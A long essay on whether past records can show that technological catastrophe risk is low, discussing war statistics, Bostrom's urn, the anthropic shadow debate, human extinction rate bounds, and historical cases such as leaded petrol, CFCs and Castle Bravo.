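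Clauset then asked whether anything changed after the Second World War. He calls a war large if it is in the deadliest quarter, which means at least 26,625 battle deaths. Large wars became about half as frequent, from 19 between 1823 and 1939 (one every 6.2 years) to 5 between 1940 and 2003 (one every 12.8 years). To test whether chance could explain this, he kept the dates on which wars began and repeatedly gave each war a size drawn at random from the historical list. These simulated histories had no trend towards smaller wars, but about 62 percent of them still contained a stretch of calm at least as long and as quiet as the one since 1940. The original study, *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018), concluded that the post-war pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be a statistically significant trend. Even with no large wars at all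 after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter.

Failing to detect a change does not show that nothing changed. A test that needs some two centuries to confirm a halving of large wars will usually miss a real halving. Clauset allows for this in his 2019 chapter, where he says that the rules may have changed, though not dramatically. A 2018 University of Colorado Boulder press release, *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII*, quotes him making the stronger claim that, at least statistically, efforts to create peace "have not changed the frequency of war". The simulations show only that the calm could easily have come about without any change. Whether the rules have changed matters because the same no-change assumption implies a 43 percent chance per century of a war at least as deadly in battle as the Second World War.

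Other statisticians have looked at much the same wars and found a change. Nils Lid Hjort compared the sizes of the 51 deadliest and found the clearest break in 1965, during the Vietnam War, with smaller wars afterwards. If nothing had changed, a difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.007). That figure probably overstates the evidence, because he first searched for the date that best separated the wars. Hjort warns that the date is very uncertain, and one of his broader tests for a change just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, found changes in the 1830s, around 1910 and 1950, and in 1994. In contrast, *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* reports that the gaps between conflicts have a heavy tail too, so an unchanging process could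 produce very long quiet spells.

Part of the dispute is about what to measure. Spagat and van Weezel, in *On the decline of war*, argue for dividing battle deaths by world population to estimate a random person's chance of dying in war. Hjort finds a significant decline on that measure. Clauset objects that population has grown so much in 200 years that dividing by it nearly always makes violence appear to fall, and that there is little evidence that wars grow in proportion to the number of people alive. I think both sides are right about their own question. Dividing by population makes sense for estimating a person's risk, but it needs a justification when the question is whether the causes of war have changed.

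The psychologist Steven Pinker gives the best-known contrary reading. He wrote *Fooled by Belligerence* in reply to the essayist Nassim Taleb, who had called the long peace a statistical illusion. Pinker uses the term for something narrower than the decline of all interstate war, namely the absence of war between great powers and between developed states. Spagat notes in a talk that this was its original meaning and that Taleb and a co-author use it more broadly. If the calm were only luck, Pinker argues, France and Germany would be as likely to fight each other now as they were in earlier centuries, which is hard to believe. Their peace has come with other changes:

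- wars between such states have fallen practically to zero;
- conquest of territory has almost disappeared as an aim and a result of war;
- conscription, the length of military service and military spending as a share of the economy have all fallen;
- developed states no longer discuss or plan wars against each other.

Pinker adds that scholars pointed out many of these changes decades ago, so nobody invented them afterwards to explain a lucky run. He has also listed other kinds of violence that declined enormously. Human sacrifice vanished, and murder in Europe became at least 35 times rarer after the Middle Ages. If he is right, a lasting decline of war would not be so implausible to begin with.

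This argument from mechanisms uses evidence other than the number of wars, so it avoids Clauset's long wait. That seems to me the right way to argue, though each supposed mechanism needs checking. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a great power's attempt at conquest, so it counts against the claim that conquest had almost disappeared. But Pinker never forecast permanent peace, and Pinker (2012) even mentioned that an ageing Putin might try to take over a former Soviet republic.

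Pinker also accepts that the probability of war may have fallen while the damage from the worst possible war has risen. Similarly, engineers may prevent more and more ordinary accidents while the worst possible accident becomes more damaging. The safety record would then look better every year until such an accident happened.

### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, describes invention as drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". People have drawn many balls, mostly white and none black so far, but they cannot put one back because they cannot un-invent things. Bostrom writes that "we have just been lucky", rather than careful or wise.

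His main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. When Szilard thought of the chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew what a bomb would require. It turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, Szilard could have tried to keep this secret, but other physicists would eventually have discovered it. Any student could then have destroyed a city, and governments could hardly have restricted materials as common as glass.

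Bostrom uses this to develop the *vulnerable world hypothesis*, which is roughly that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states become much better at preventing crimes and cooperating with each other. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He considers the question open, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false.

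If people have drawn 30 balls at random from an urn of 100 and all were white, someone who began with even odds between no black balls and ten should now be about 98 percent sure that there are none, because ten black balls would make 30 white draws very unlikely. But if the alternative is a single black ball, it had a 70 percent chance of still being in the urn after 30 draws, so even odds become only 59 percent in favour of no black ball. Bostrom's hypothesis needs just one, so a long white run is weak evidence against it, even though it is good evidence that black balls are not common. The run does not support his remark about luck either, because an urn with only white balls would produce the same result. The case for luck has to come from stories like Szilard's.

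In *Drawing blanks and winning*, Engler and Fischer (2024) try to quantify the risk if Bostrom's hypothesis is correct. Such calculations depend heavily on how people draw from the urn, and Bostrom concedes that the metaphor has important limitations. People tend to find the easy inventions first rather than picking at random, and the easy ones may be less powerful. If so, the early draws are weak evidence about the later ones, and the risk could rise as the urn empties. On the other hand, unlike someone drawing balls blind, inventors can sometimes foresee what an invention will do. A laboratory that suspects a design is dangerous can test it on a small scale or leave it alone.

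The danger an invention poses can also change, because it depends on what else a society has. A vaccine or a better detector may turn a black ball grey, and Bostrom allows for this when he writes of vulnerabilities that open and close. Some of his critics accept that black balls may exist but object to his remedies. Bostrom says the worst cases he describes would require constant worldwide surveillance, and *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* denies that this would help. That is a serious objection to the policy, but it does not make drawing a black ball any less likely.

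The claim that people cannot put balls back, meaning that they cannot undo an invention, is true of knowledge but much less true of use. Chemists still know how to make chlorofluorocarbons, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, but governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase them out because they were damaging the ozone layer.

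## Whether our own survival biases the record

The historian's list of 30 technologies could never have included one that killed everybody. Some critics think this ruins the argument from outcomes. Survivors will always find that they have survived, however dangerous their past was, so the critics say that survivors can learn nothing from a clean record.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) gave this idea its name. The anthropic shadow is the set of past catastrophes that nobody could observe, because they would have left no observers. The paper is mainly about natural hazards such as asteroids and huge volcanic eruptions, whose frequency scientists estimate partly from traces in the ground. If an asteroid 100 kilometres wide had hit the Earth in the last million years, nobody would be here to find the crater. The paper argues that the lack of such a crater therefore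 doesn't show that such impacts are extremely rare.

The main example from Ćirković and colleagues is an eruption that has an even chance of happening in a million years, and that people have a 10 percent chance of surviving. Among 200 such planets, we would expect 100 to have no eruption and remain inhabited. The other 100 would have an eruption, and people would survive on 10 of them. Of the 110 inhabited planets, 10, or about 9 percent, would have an eruption in their past. The true probability was 50 percent, which is 5.5 times higher. The gap widens as eruptions get deadlier, and if nobody can survive one, no inhabited planet will have one on record. For such events, Ćirković and colleagues say that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

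Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, had already made a similar claim about the cosmos. Our survival, they wrote, doesn't rule out that something sterilises a typical region of space every 10,000 years, because the Earth might just have been extremely lucky. So they looked for evidence that doesn't depend on our being alive. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole in the past 4.6 billion years, and astronomers can see many stars more than 10 billion years old. This is good evidence against most of the disasters people feared from particle colliders.

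The exception is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different state. It would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it destroy another planet before it arrived here. Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age to estimate how often such disasters happen. If they were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded, with 99.9 percent confidence, that one strikes a habitable planet less than about once in a billion years.

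Kent replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005) that the argument from the Earth's late formation works only for disasters that also stop planets from forming. An asteroid can't destroy a planet that doesn't exist yet, so the Earth's late formation isn't evidence of how often asteroids destroy planets. Vacuum decay would prevent later planets from forming, so the argument still seems to work there, the one case where it was needed.

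### Four eruptions in a hundred generations

Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this effort to avoid a bias was unnecessary. The calculation with 200 planets is correct, but it starts from a known risk and works out what survivors will typically find. A geologist has to reason in the opposite direction, from what she has found to the unknown risk.

Thomas uses an imaginary case called Supervolcano. Before each generation, a supervolcano erupts with unknown probability P, and life survives each eruption with known probability Q. Jack, who lives many generations after the start, tries to estimate P by counting the past eruptions.

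Suppose that Jack finds 4 eruptions in 100 generations, and that life had a 10 percent chance of surviving each. The obvious estimate of P is 4 percent. Someone who worries about the shadow would correct it as follows:

1. Life gets through a generation if there is no eruption, which has probability 1 − P, or if there is one and life survives it, which has probability 0.1P.
2. In histories where life survives, the expected share of generations with an eruption is therefore 0.1P/(1 − P + 0.1P), or 0.1P/(1 − 0.9P).
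3. Jack observed a share of 0.04. Solving 0.1P/(1 − 0.9P) = 0.04 gives P = 0.04/0.136, or about 0.29.

On this reasoning the true rate is 29 percent, more than seven times what Jack observed.

But the correction leaves out some of Jack's evidence, that life is still there. If P were 29 percent, life would have about a 73.5 percent chance of surviving each generation, and a 0.735¹⁰⁰ chance, or roughly 4 in 100 trillion, of surviving 100 in a row. If P were 4 percent, the chance of surviving all 100 would be 0.964¹⁰⁰, or 2.6 percent. So life's survival is very strong evidence for the lower rate.

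| | If P is 4% | If P is 29% |
|---|---|---|
| Life survives 100 generations | 2.6% | 4 in 100 trillion |
| Exactly 4 eruptions, given that life survived | 0.08% | 20% |
| Both | 2 in 100,000 | 9 in a quadrillion |

The supposed bias comes entirely from the second row. Among surviving histories, four eruptions are about 250 times more likely at a rate of 29 percent than at a rate of 4 percent. The first row favours 4 percent by a factor of nearly 600 billion. Together, the two rows favour 4 percent by about 2 billion to one. Thomas compares the mistake of relying on the second row alone to base-rate neglect, as when a patient trusts a negative test without considering how likely the disease was beforehand.

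The same calculation shows that no other rate does better than 4 percent. The probability of four eruptions, all of which life survives, is

3,921,225 × P⁴ × (1 − P)⁹⁶ × 0.1⁴,

where the first number counts the ways to place four eruptions among 100 generations. How deadly eruptions are affects only the last factor, which is the same for every value of P and so can't favour one over another. The rest is the formula for getting four heads in 100 tosses of a biased coin, and it is highest at P = 0.04. Jack still has the usual uncertainty of a small sample, since rates from about 1 to 10 percent fit his count reasonably well. But he has no reason to move his estimate up to 29.

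A more general model in *Anthropic Shadow* leads to the same answer. It treats both the frequency and the deadliness of disasters as unknown. Its formula, like the one above, separates the two, so the estimate of frequency is the same as it would be for a coin. In this model, if Jack did not already know how deadly eruptions are, surviving four in a row would suggest that they are much less deadly than 90 percent. If he found no eruptions, he could conclude that they are rare, but he would learn nothing about how bad one would be. Similarly, if a technology has never had a serious accident, we can conclude that such accidents are rare, but we learn nothing about how bad one would be.

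### Reasoning from one's own existence

Many people still feel that Jack's evidence is suspect because he could not have found anything else. Thomas answers with a story about diet. David seeks out ten 100-year-olds who eat Mediterranean food and notes that none has died of a heart attack. He has learned nothing about the food, because he would have found some 100-year-olds even if it were unhealthy. If he had instead picked ten people at random in their youth, and all ten had reached 100, he would have good evidence for the diet. In both versions his ten people could not have died young, since they are 100, but the evidence differs because of how he selected them.

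To find out which version Jack's case resembles, Thomas adds Jill, who lives on Mars and faces no volcanoes. She could have watched life on Earth die out, but like Jack, she sees four eruptions and no extinction. It seems natural for her to estimate 4 percent. Jack and Jill can share everything they know about the history of both planets, so the only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Thomas doesn't see how that could be evidence about volcanoes.

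The same point applies to a climber who owns two old ropes and can't tell them apart. One breaks in nine falls out of ten, and the other in one out of ten. She takes one at random, falls, and the rope holds. She should keep using it, because she has an 82 percent chance of surviving another fall on that rope and only an 18 percent chance on the other. The anthropic shadow argument implies that she has learned nothing and might as well switch, since she would have died if the rope had broken and so could never have observed that result.

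There are still two ways to resist Thomas's conclusion, and both depend on how people should reason from the fact that they exist. In the first, a man named Jacob has forgotten who he is and thinks the world contains either 10 people or 100. The chance that he is Jacob is 1 in 10 in the small world and 1 in 100 in the large one, so learning that he is Jacob multiplies the odds of the small world by ten. Deadly eruptions lead to fewer people, so someone who reasons this way from the start may estimate a higher eruption rate than the record suggests. The *doomsday argument* uses similar reasoning to conclude that humanity will probably end sooner than people think.

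Thomas replies that someone who knows a coin is fair should normally expect heads half the time, without first working out how the toss might change the number of people who ever live. He would keep this rule for people who know who they are, and "let the chips fall where they may" in the bizarre case of someone who doesn't. He accepts that philosophers dispute this. Even if he is wrong, the number of observers would affect Jill's estimate as well as Jack's, so the problem would not come from Jack's inability to observe his own extinction.

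The other objection relies on the universe being very large. If enough inhabited planets have the same eruption rate, life on some of them will reach the hundredth generation almost whatever that rate is. Suppose Jack thinks of himself as a random pick from the people in their planets' hundredth generation. He can then learn nothing about the rate from his own survival, just as David learned nothing from people he had chosen because they were 100, so the estimate of 29 percent stands.

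This reasoning is valid, but it requires Jack to leave out everyone who lived in an earlier generation, which is hard to justify. It is also unclear what would count as the same stage of history on another planet. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) is the rule that people should reason as if they were picked at random from all observers in some class. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* argues that even this rule does not generally support the shadow. It also disputes the claim that surviving the Cold War without nuclear war is evidence of nothing. If the essay and Thomas are right, people can take the 81 years without a nuclear war between states at face value, though those years remain weak evidence about small risks.

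### How long humans have lasted

The age of our species gives a much longer record than 81 years. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used it to set an upper bound on the risk from all natural causes together, including undiscovered ones. If the risk of extinction is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has survived at least 200,000 years. The chance of surviving that long is one in ten if the yearly risk is 1 in 87,000, and about one in a million if it is 1 in 14,000. So the yearly risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the 1 in 87,000 bound to 1 in 870,000.

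Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took the possibility of a shadow seriously and tested for it. Perhaps a species needs a long time to develop language, writing and science, so that anyone able to date fossils will find a long past behind them. The researchers modelled this development in four ways:

- it has the same chance of happening every year;
- its chance rises over time;
- it needs several steps in a row;
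- it takes a fixed period.

In the first model, the limits on μ rise by less than a factor of two, even if science would normally take billions of years to appear. This is because when extinction is likely, only a species that develops science very quickly survives long enough to have it. If species typically lasted 1,000 years, the few that produced scientists would usually have existed for about 1,000 years by then, whereas ours has existed for 200,000.

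The second and third models give similar results unless early science is almost impossible. The fourth can hide a high risk completely, because it allows no early scientists. If science always took 200,000 years, every scientist would find a past at least that long. The researchers think such a fixed timetable is implausible, since cultural change depends partly on chance. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. If some groups could be more than 100,000 years ahead of others, the timetable was probably not fixed.

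Thomas thinks that even the fourth model needs no correction. It assumes that humans lived long enough to develop science, and counts only what their age adds to that as evidence. But living that long is already evidence of a low risk. When he includes this evidence, the original limits return in all four models. The two papers therefore disagree about method but reach nearly the same figures.

Other evidence supports those figures and depends much less on our own survival. The highest extinction rate the 2019 paper cites for mammals is 1.8 per million species per year, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance for each species each year. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years.

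Very large volcanic eruptions are harder to reconcile with the limit of 1 in 87,000. One estimate is that they happen once every 17,000 years, so the limit can hold only if fewer than about one in five would end our species. At that rate, our species would have lived through about a dozen, so they are probably not very deadly to it. In 2010, Ćirković and colleagues suggested that the Toba eruption in Indonesia 74,000 years ago might have left only about 1,000 people alive. Later evidence makes such a narrow escape less likely. People in South Africa thrived before and after Toba, and most species of great ape show no sign of a population crash at the time.

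### Hazards younger than the record

These results help the optimist in one respect, because a critic can't dismiss a good record of past technologies just by saying that nobody would be here if it had been bad. Even if our survival did bias the record, it would hide little of it. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, across all the environments where humans live, to end the species. A technology that killed half of humanity would still appear in the record, because many people would survive to document it.

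The long record of human survival is much less useful for judging new technologies, because it covers only the hazards that people were exposed to. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues limit their result to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history, which excludes nuclear weapons and engineered diseases.

The record can still be informative when a technology makes an old hazard worse. Suppose someone claims that natural diseases now have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year. For this to fit the record, modern conditions such as air travel must have multiplied the old risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 using the most optimistic limit on that risk. The claim might be true, but whoever makes it has to explain such a large increase.

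The record is even more useful when a machine repeats something that nature already does, as particle colliders do. Tegmark and Bostrom assumed that cosmic rays produce dangerous collisions, if any exist, at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do. From this they concluded that the yearly risk from accelerators is below one in a trillion. Kent objected that, on sufficiently cautious assumptions, the physicists' report behind the factor of 1,000 supports only a factor of ten. He also denied that one in a trillion is obviously small enough when the loss would include all future generations.

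For a new kind of hazard, we can count only the years since it appeared. The calculation that gave a yearly limit of 1 in 87,000 from 200,000 years of survival gives about 1 in 36 from the 81 years of nuclear weapons, so survival alone is compatible with a yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war of almost 3 percent. Almost everyone thinks the risk is lower, based on what they know about arsenals, governments and the effects of smoke on the climate, not on survival alone. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues make a rough guess by combining Kennedy's estimate of the odds of war in 1962 with an assumption that one nuclear war in 1,000 would end humanity. That gives a risk of at least 1 in 3,000 for that year, more than four times their most cautious limit for all natural causes together.

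For a ten-year-old hazard, the same calculation allows a yearly risk of about 1 in 5, and for a one-year-old hazard it allows 90 percent. Survival rules out only risks above these limits, and the actual risk may be tiny. Showing that it is tiny requires evidence about how the technology works, or about what happened with earlier technologies that could fail in similar ways.

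## How past technologies turned out, and why

Historians know a good deal about how five technologies turned out: textile machines, the engines that replaced working horses, leaded petrol, chlorofluorocarbons and nuclear weapons. Something went badly wrong with each, which is partly why they are famous, so they can't be used to estimate a base rate. They are more useful for checking the argument from mechanisms, which requires that failures start small, that somebody notices them and that they are repaired in time.

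### Spinning machines and power looms

Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s, but only 300 hours with a power-assisted machine by about 1795, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). The cheap yarn created a boom in weaving, which people still did at home on handlooms, and many former spinners took it up. The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond later wrote that many economists of the day generalised from this and expected the next machines to be equally painless. In 1819 David Ricardo, the leading economist in Parliament, told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour.

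By then the power loom had arrived. Handloom weavers had earned about 240 pence a week in 1806, twice as much as cotton factory workers. By 1820 they earned 99 pence, and their wages had more than halved after adjusting for prices. In 1821 Ricardo added a chapter to his main book admitting that he had changed his mind about machinery. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably persuaded him, though nobody has found a passage in which he says so.

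They also blame the power loom for the collapse in pay, but their figures are consistent with another cause. In 1820 Britain had only about 14,000 power looms, compared with 240,000 handloom weavers, up from 184,000 in 1806. Weaving was easy to learn, so newcomers kept entering the trade while pay fell. That influx probably caused much of the early fall in pay, and the power loom kept pay from ever recovering.

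The economists may have been wrong about the spinning machines too. Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that hand spinning employed about 700,000 people around 1770, or 8 percent of the British population. Nearly all were women, and many lived in farming villages far from the new mills. When a royal commission surveyed parishes in the 1830s, 34 percent of the 1,563 that replied reported little or irregular work for women, and 14 percent reported none. Even in 1851, textile factories directly employed less than 1 percent of the population, and over half of those workers were men and boys. Britain kept no unemployment statistics, so Schneider relies on written descriptions and can't say how many women permanently lost their livelihoods. But the loss was clearly large, and economists who looked mainly at cotton districts would have missed most of it.

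The effect on British workers as a whole is harder to determine. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) found that output per worker rose by 46 percent from 1780 to 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. He named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of industrial Manchester in the 1840s, as that period was ending.

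Other economic historians dispute the size of the gap. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2020) corrects the 46 percent to 39. The wage figure is less certain still, because nobody knows exactly what workers earned in a year or what they paid for food and rent. Allen's 12 percent comes from a series by Charles Feinstein, and combining Feinstein's money wages with Allen's price index gives 18 percent. Gregory Clark, using different wages and prices, gets a much larger rise. Humphries and Weisdorf also find a much larger rise in *Unreal Wages?*, which uses the pay of workers hired by the year, whereas most earlier estimates multiply a day's wage by a guess at the number of days worked.

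| Estimate | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% |
| Feinstein's wages, Allen's prices | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

Output per worker rose by 39 percent, and wage growth fell far short of that, almost matched it or slightly exceeded it, depending on the row. Allen rejects Clark's series, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the two higher figures. Even on the lower ones, employers may not have taken a growing share at the workers' expense. Crafts divided wages by the price of what Britain produced, rather than what workers bought, and found that labour's share of national income rose from about 56 percent in 1800 to 60 percent in 1860. The price of British exports such as cotton cloth was falling fast, so foreign customers received some of the gains. The share going to profits also rose, but mostly at the expense of landowners'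 rents.

Crafts also makes a point that helps the optimist. Britain's population grew about three times as fast between 1770 and 1820 as it had before. Judging by earlier centuries, this growth should have cut real wages by about 25 percent, but wages rose slightly. Without the machines, ordinary workers might well have been poorer.

Wages are only part of a standard of living. Life expectancy in England and Wales was 41.1 years in the 1810s and 41.2 in the 1860s, according to a table published by the Bank of England, even though it rose in London, other large towns, small towns and the countryside. The national average hardly changed because people were moving from the countryside, where life expectancy at birth was 46.5 years by the 1860s, to large towns, where it was 33.

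In Allen's model, the new machines raised the demand for capital and so raised profits, which owners invested. Wages began to rise along with output after about 1840, once there was enough capital to equip the workforce. Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, adds that weavers, who made up a tenth of the male workforce in 1820, moved into other hand trades such as stocking knitting and drove down pay there as well. The average wage therefore rose only when factories had completely replaced the hand trades. Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on new kinds of work, such as railway jobs from the 1830s, and on workers' political and bargaining power. Before 1832, fewer than one man in ten could vote, and the government stopped workers from bargaining together. These explanations are compatible, and it is hard to tell from one country how much each contributed.

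None of this came soon enough for the weavers. A man who was 25 in 1806 was 59 in 1840.

### Working horses

Steam power increased the demand for horses. Railways carried goods between towns, and horses had to haul them to and from the station. Americans kept about 4 million horses and mules in 1840 and about 26 million on farms alone around 1918. A forecaster at that time would have had about eighty years of evidence that engines created more work for horses than they destroyed.

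Lorries and tractors then took over the work that horses still did. American farmers had about a thousand tractors in 1910 and nearly 5 million in 1960, when only about 3 million horses and mules were left on farms. Owners bred fewer animals and sold many of the rest for slaughter. Farmers gained a great deal, because horses and mules had eaten the crops from roughly a quarter of the country's harvested land. Blacksmiths and harness makers lost their trades, but most could find other work. No new work replaced what the horses had done, and the United States now has perhaps 7 million of them, kept mostly for riding.

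Clark explains in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that there was always some wage at which horses could have kept their jobs, but it no longer covered the cost of their feed. Displaced workers may likewise earn too little to live on, even if, as people often say, they can always find something that is worth paying them to do.

Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* asks whether there could be a "peak human" as there was a peak horse, now that machines can replace mental as well as physical work. The comparison is limited because people, unlike horses, can own machines, vote, learn a trade and choose not to have children, and they have often used these abilities to get a share of the gains from machines. The decline of horses also isn't evidence that technology turns out badly for its inventors, because the tractor did what its inventors wanted. But it does show that a long record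 of rising employment can end when a machine takes over the last task that workers were needed for.

### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. People already knew that lead was poisonous, and in October 1924 five workers making the additive at a New Jersey refinery went mad and died.

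The makers of leaded petrol suspended sales, and in May 1925 the US Surgeon General called a conference. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, feared that the poisoning would come on so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public noticed. A government committee then spent seven months examining garage workers and drivers. It found no good reason for a ban, but recommended further study as use of the fuel grew. The government didn't follow this up, and for the next forty years scientists paid by the industry did most of the research.

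Henderson was right. *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimated that about 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had had harmful amounts of lead in their blood as small children. It put the total loss at 824 million IQ points, an average of 2.6 per person and nearly 6 for people born in the late 1960s. These figures are rough because they come from a model that combines petrol sales, blood tests and studies of how lead affects children. But blood tests confirm that petrol was a major source. The average lead level in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990, as leaded petrol disappeared from filling stations.

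The harm fell mostly on children. Neither they nor their parents could detect it, because a child who loses three IQ points looks like any other child. Researchers found it by comparing large groups, which few of them tried before the 1970s.

Even then, the correction was partly accidental. The Clean Air Act of 1970 forced carmakers to reduce other pollutants, which they did from 1975 with catalytic converters. Lead ruins these converters, so the companies that had introduced leaded petrol now needed unleaded petrol. The US government cut the permitted amount of lead sharply in the mid-1980s and banned it for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021, 96 years after the Surgeon General's conference.

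Every step of the argument from mechanisms went wrong here in some way. The first failure was small, and people noticed it and fixed it by making the factories safer. This stopped workers from dying within days but left the much larger problem of everybody else being slowly poisoned.

### Chlorofluorocarbons

Midgley also led the team that developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants in 1928. Refrigerators at the time used toxic or flammable gases. CFCs were neither, and they hardly reacted with anything, so they seemed ideal.

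In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland pointed out that this was the problem. Since nothing near the ground destroys CFCs, they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine then attacks ozone, the gas that shields life below from most of that light:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can react again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

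At that time nobody had measured any ozone loss. The United States nevertheless banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, over the industry's objections, but worldwide production later began to grow again. In 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about 40 percent since the 1960s. No model had predicted this. Chemists soon worked out that ice clouds in the very cold polar air were speeding up the destruction. In 1987 researchers flew an aircraft into the ozone hole and found that ozone dropped almost exactly where chlorine monoxide (ClO) rose. Molina and Rowland were right about the danger but underestimated how quickly it could appear.

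Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, 13 years after the warning. At first it required them only to halve CFC production, but later amendments ended production in rich countries by 1996 and almost everywhere else by 2010. A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they expected to profit from substitutes, which made agreement much easier. CFCs stay in the air for decades, though, so scientists don't expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level until about 2066.

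In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, Newman and colleagues (2009) used a computer model of the atmosphere to estimate what the Montreal Protocol prevented. They assumed that production of ozone-destroying chemicals kept growing by 3 percent a year. In the model, the world loses 17 percent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065, compared with 1980. By 2060, the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn has more than doubled in northern countries in summer. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics stays about the same until 2053 and is almost gone by 2058.

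The model's result depends heavily on its assumed growth of 3 percent a year, which multiplies production by ten between 1987 and 2065. Even without a treaty, voters alarmed by sunburn and worried companies would probably have acted long before then. The model therefore probably overstates what would have happened, but it is still good evidence that unrestrained use was dangerous.

If CFCs count as a technology that ended acceptably, it is because people acted on warnings about the ozone layer. People sometimes mention those warnings as a scare that came to nothing, but a good outcome after people acted doesn't show that the warnings were unnecessary. Calling them a false alarm would require showing that the ozone layer would have survived continued use of CFCs. Such a record supports confidence in a new technology only if people will act on warnings again.

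Anyone whose prediction of disaster fails can claim that the warning prevented it, but that claim needs evidence that the danger existed and that the response removed it. For ozone, scientists measured the chemical process and the ozone loss, and atmospheric chlorine fell after production of ozone-depleting chemicals stopped. There is much less evidence that protest marches prevented a nuclear war.

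In *Which Future?*, an essay on the risks of new technology, Nielsen (2026) lists both leaded petrol and CFCs as inventions whose well-meaning inventors ignored the naysayers. This description fits leaded petrol much better. CFCs had no serious critics for over forty years, because nobody had considered their effect on the stratosphere. The CFC case is more worrying in one way, since even a careful society would have approved them.

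### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. Nielsen explains that the fuel contained two forms of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7, and that the designers expected only lithium-6 to contribute. But the fast neutrons in the explosion split the lithium-7 and produced tritium, an excellent fuel for a hydrogen bomb.

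In 1952, the United States had tested a more powerful device than the designers expected this one to be, without such a surprise. But the earlier device used liquid deuterium rather than lithium fuel, so the designers could not have learned anything about lithium-7 from that test or from more tests like it.

The test harmed people who had no part in it. Radioactive ash fell on the inhabitants of Rongelap, an atoll more than 100 kilometres away, and the US Navy took two days to evacuate them. It also fell on the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. Nielsen writes that more than a thousand people received serious doses of radiation, and that the number of deaths is disputed. The test caused an international outcry, and nine years later, in 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. The agreement came because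 fallout had reached people whose governments and newspapers could object.

Nielsen adds that in 1946 physicists had studied whether a hydrogen bomb could ignite the nitrogen in the air and end nearly all life on Earth. They correctly concluded that it couldn't, but equally capable physicists were wrong about the lithium. There was good reason to trust the nitrogen calculation more, because it had a wide margin for error and the lithium assumption had none. Still, it is uncomfortable that judging a risk to nearly all life depended on a calculation.

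### Two near misses

Nielsen also writes that at least twice a single person chose to stop a full-scale nuclear exchange. He means Vasili Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov. Good evidence supports both stories, but historians dispute how close either incident came to war.

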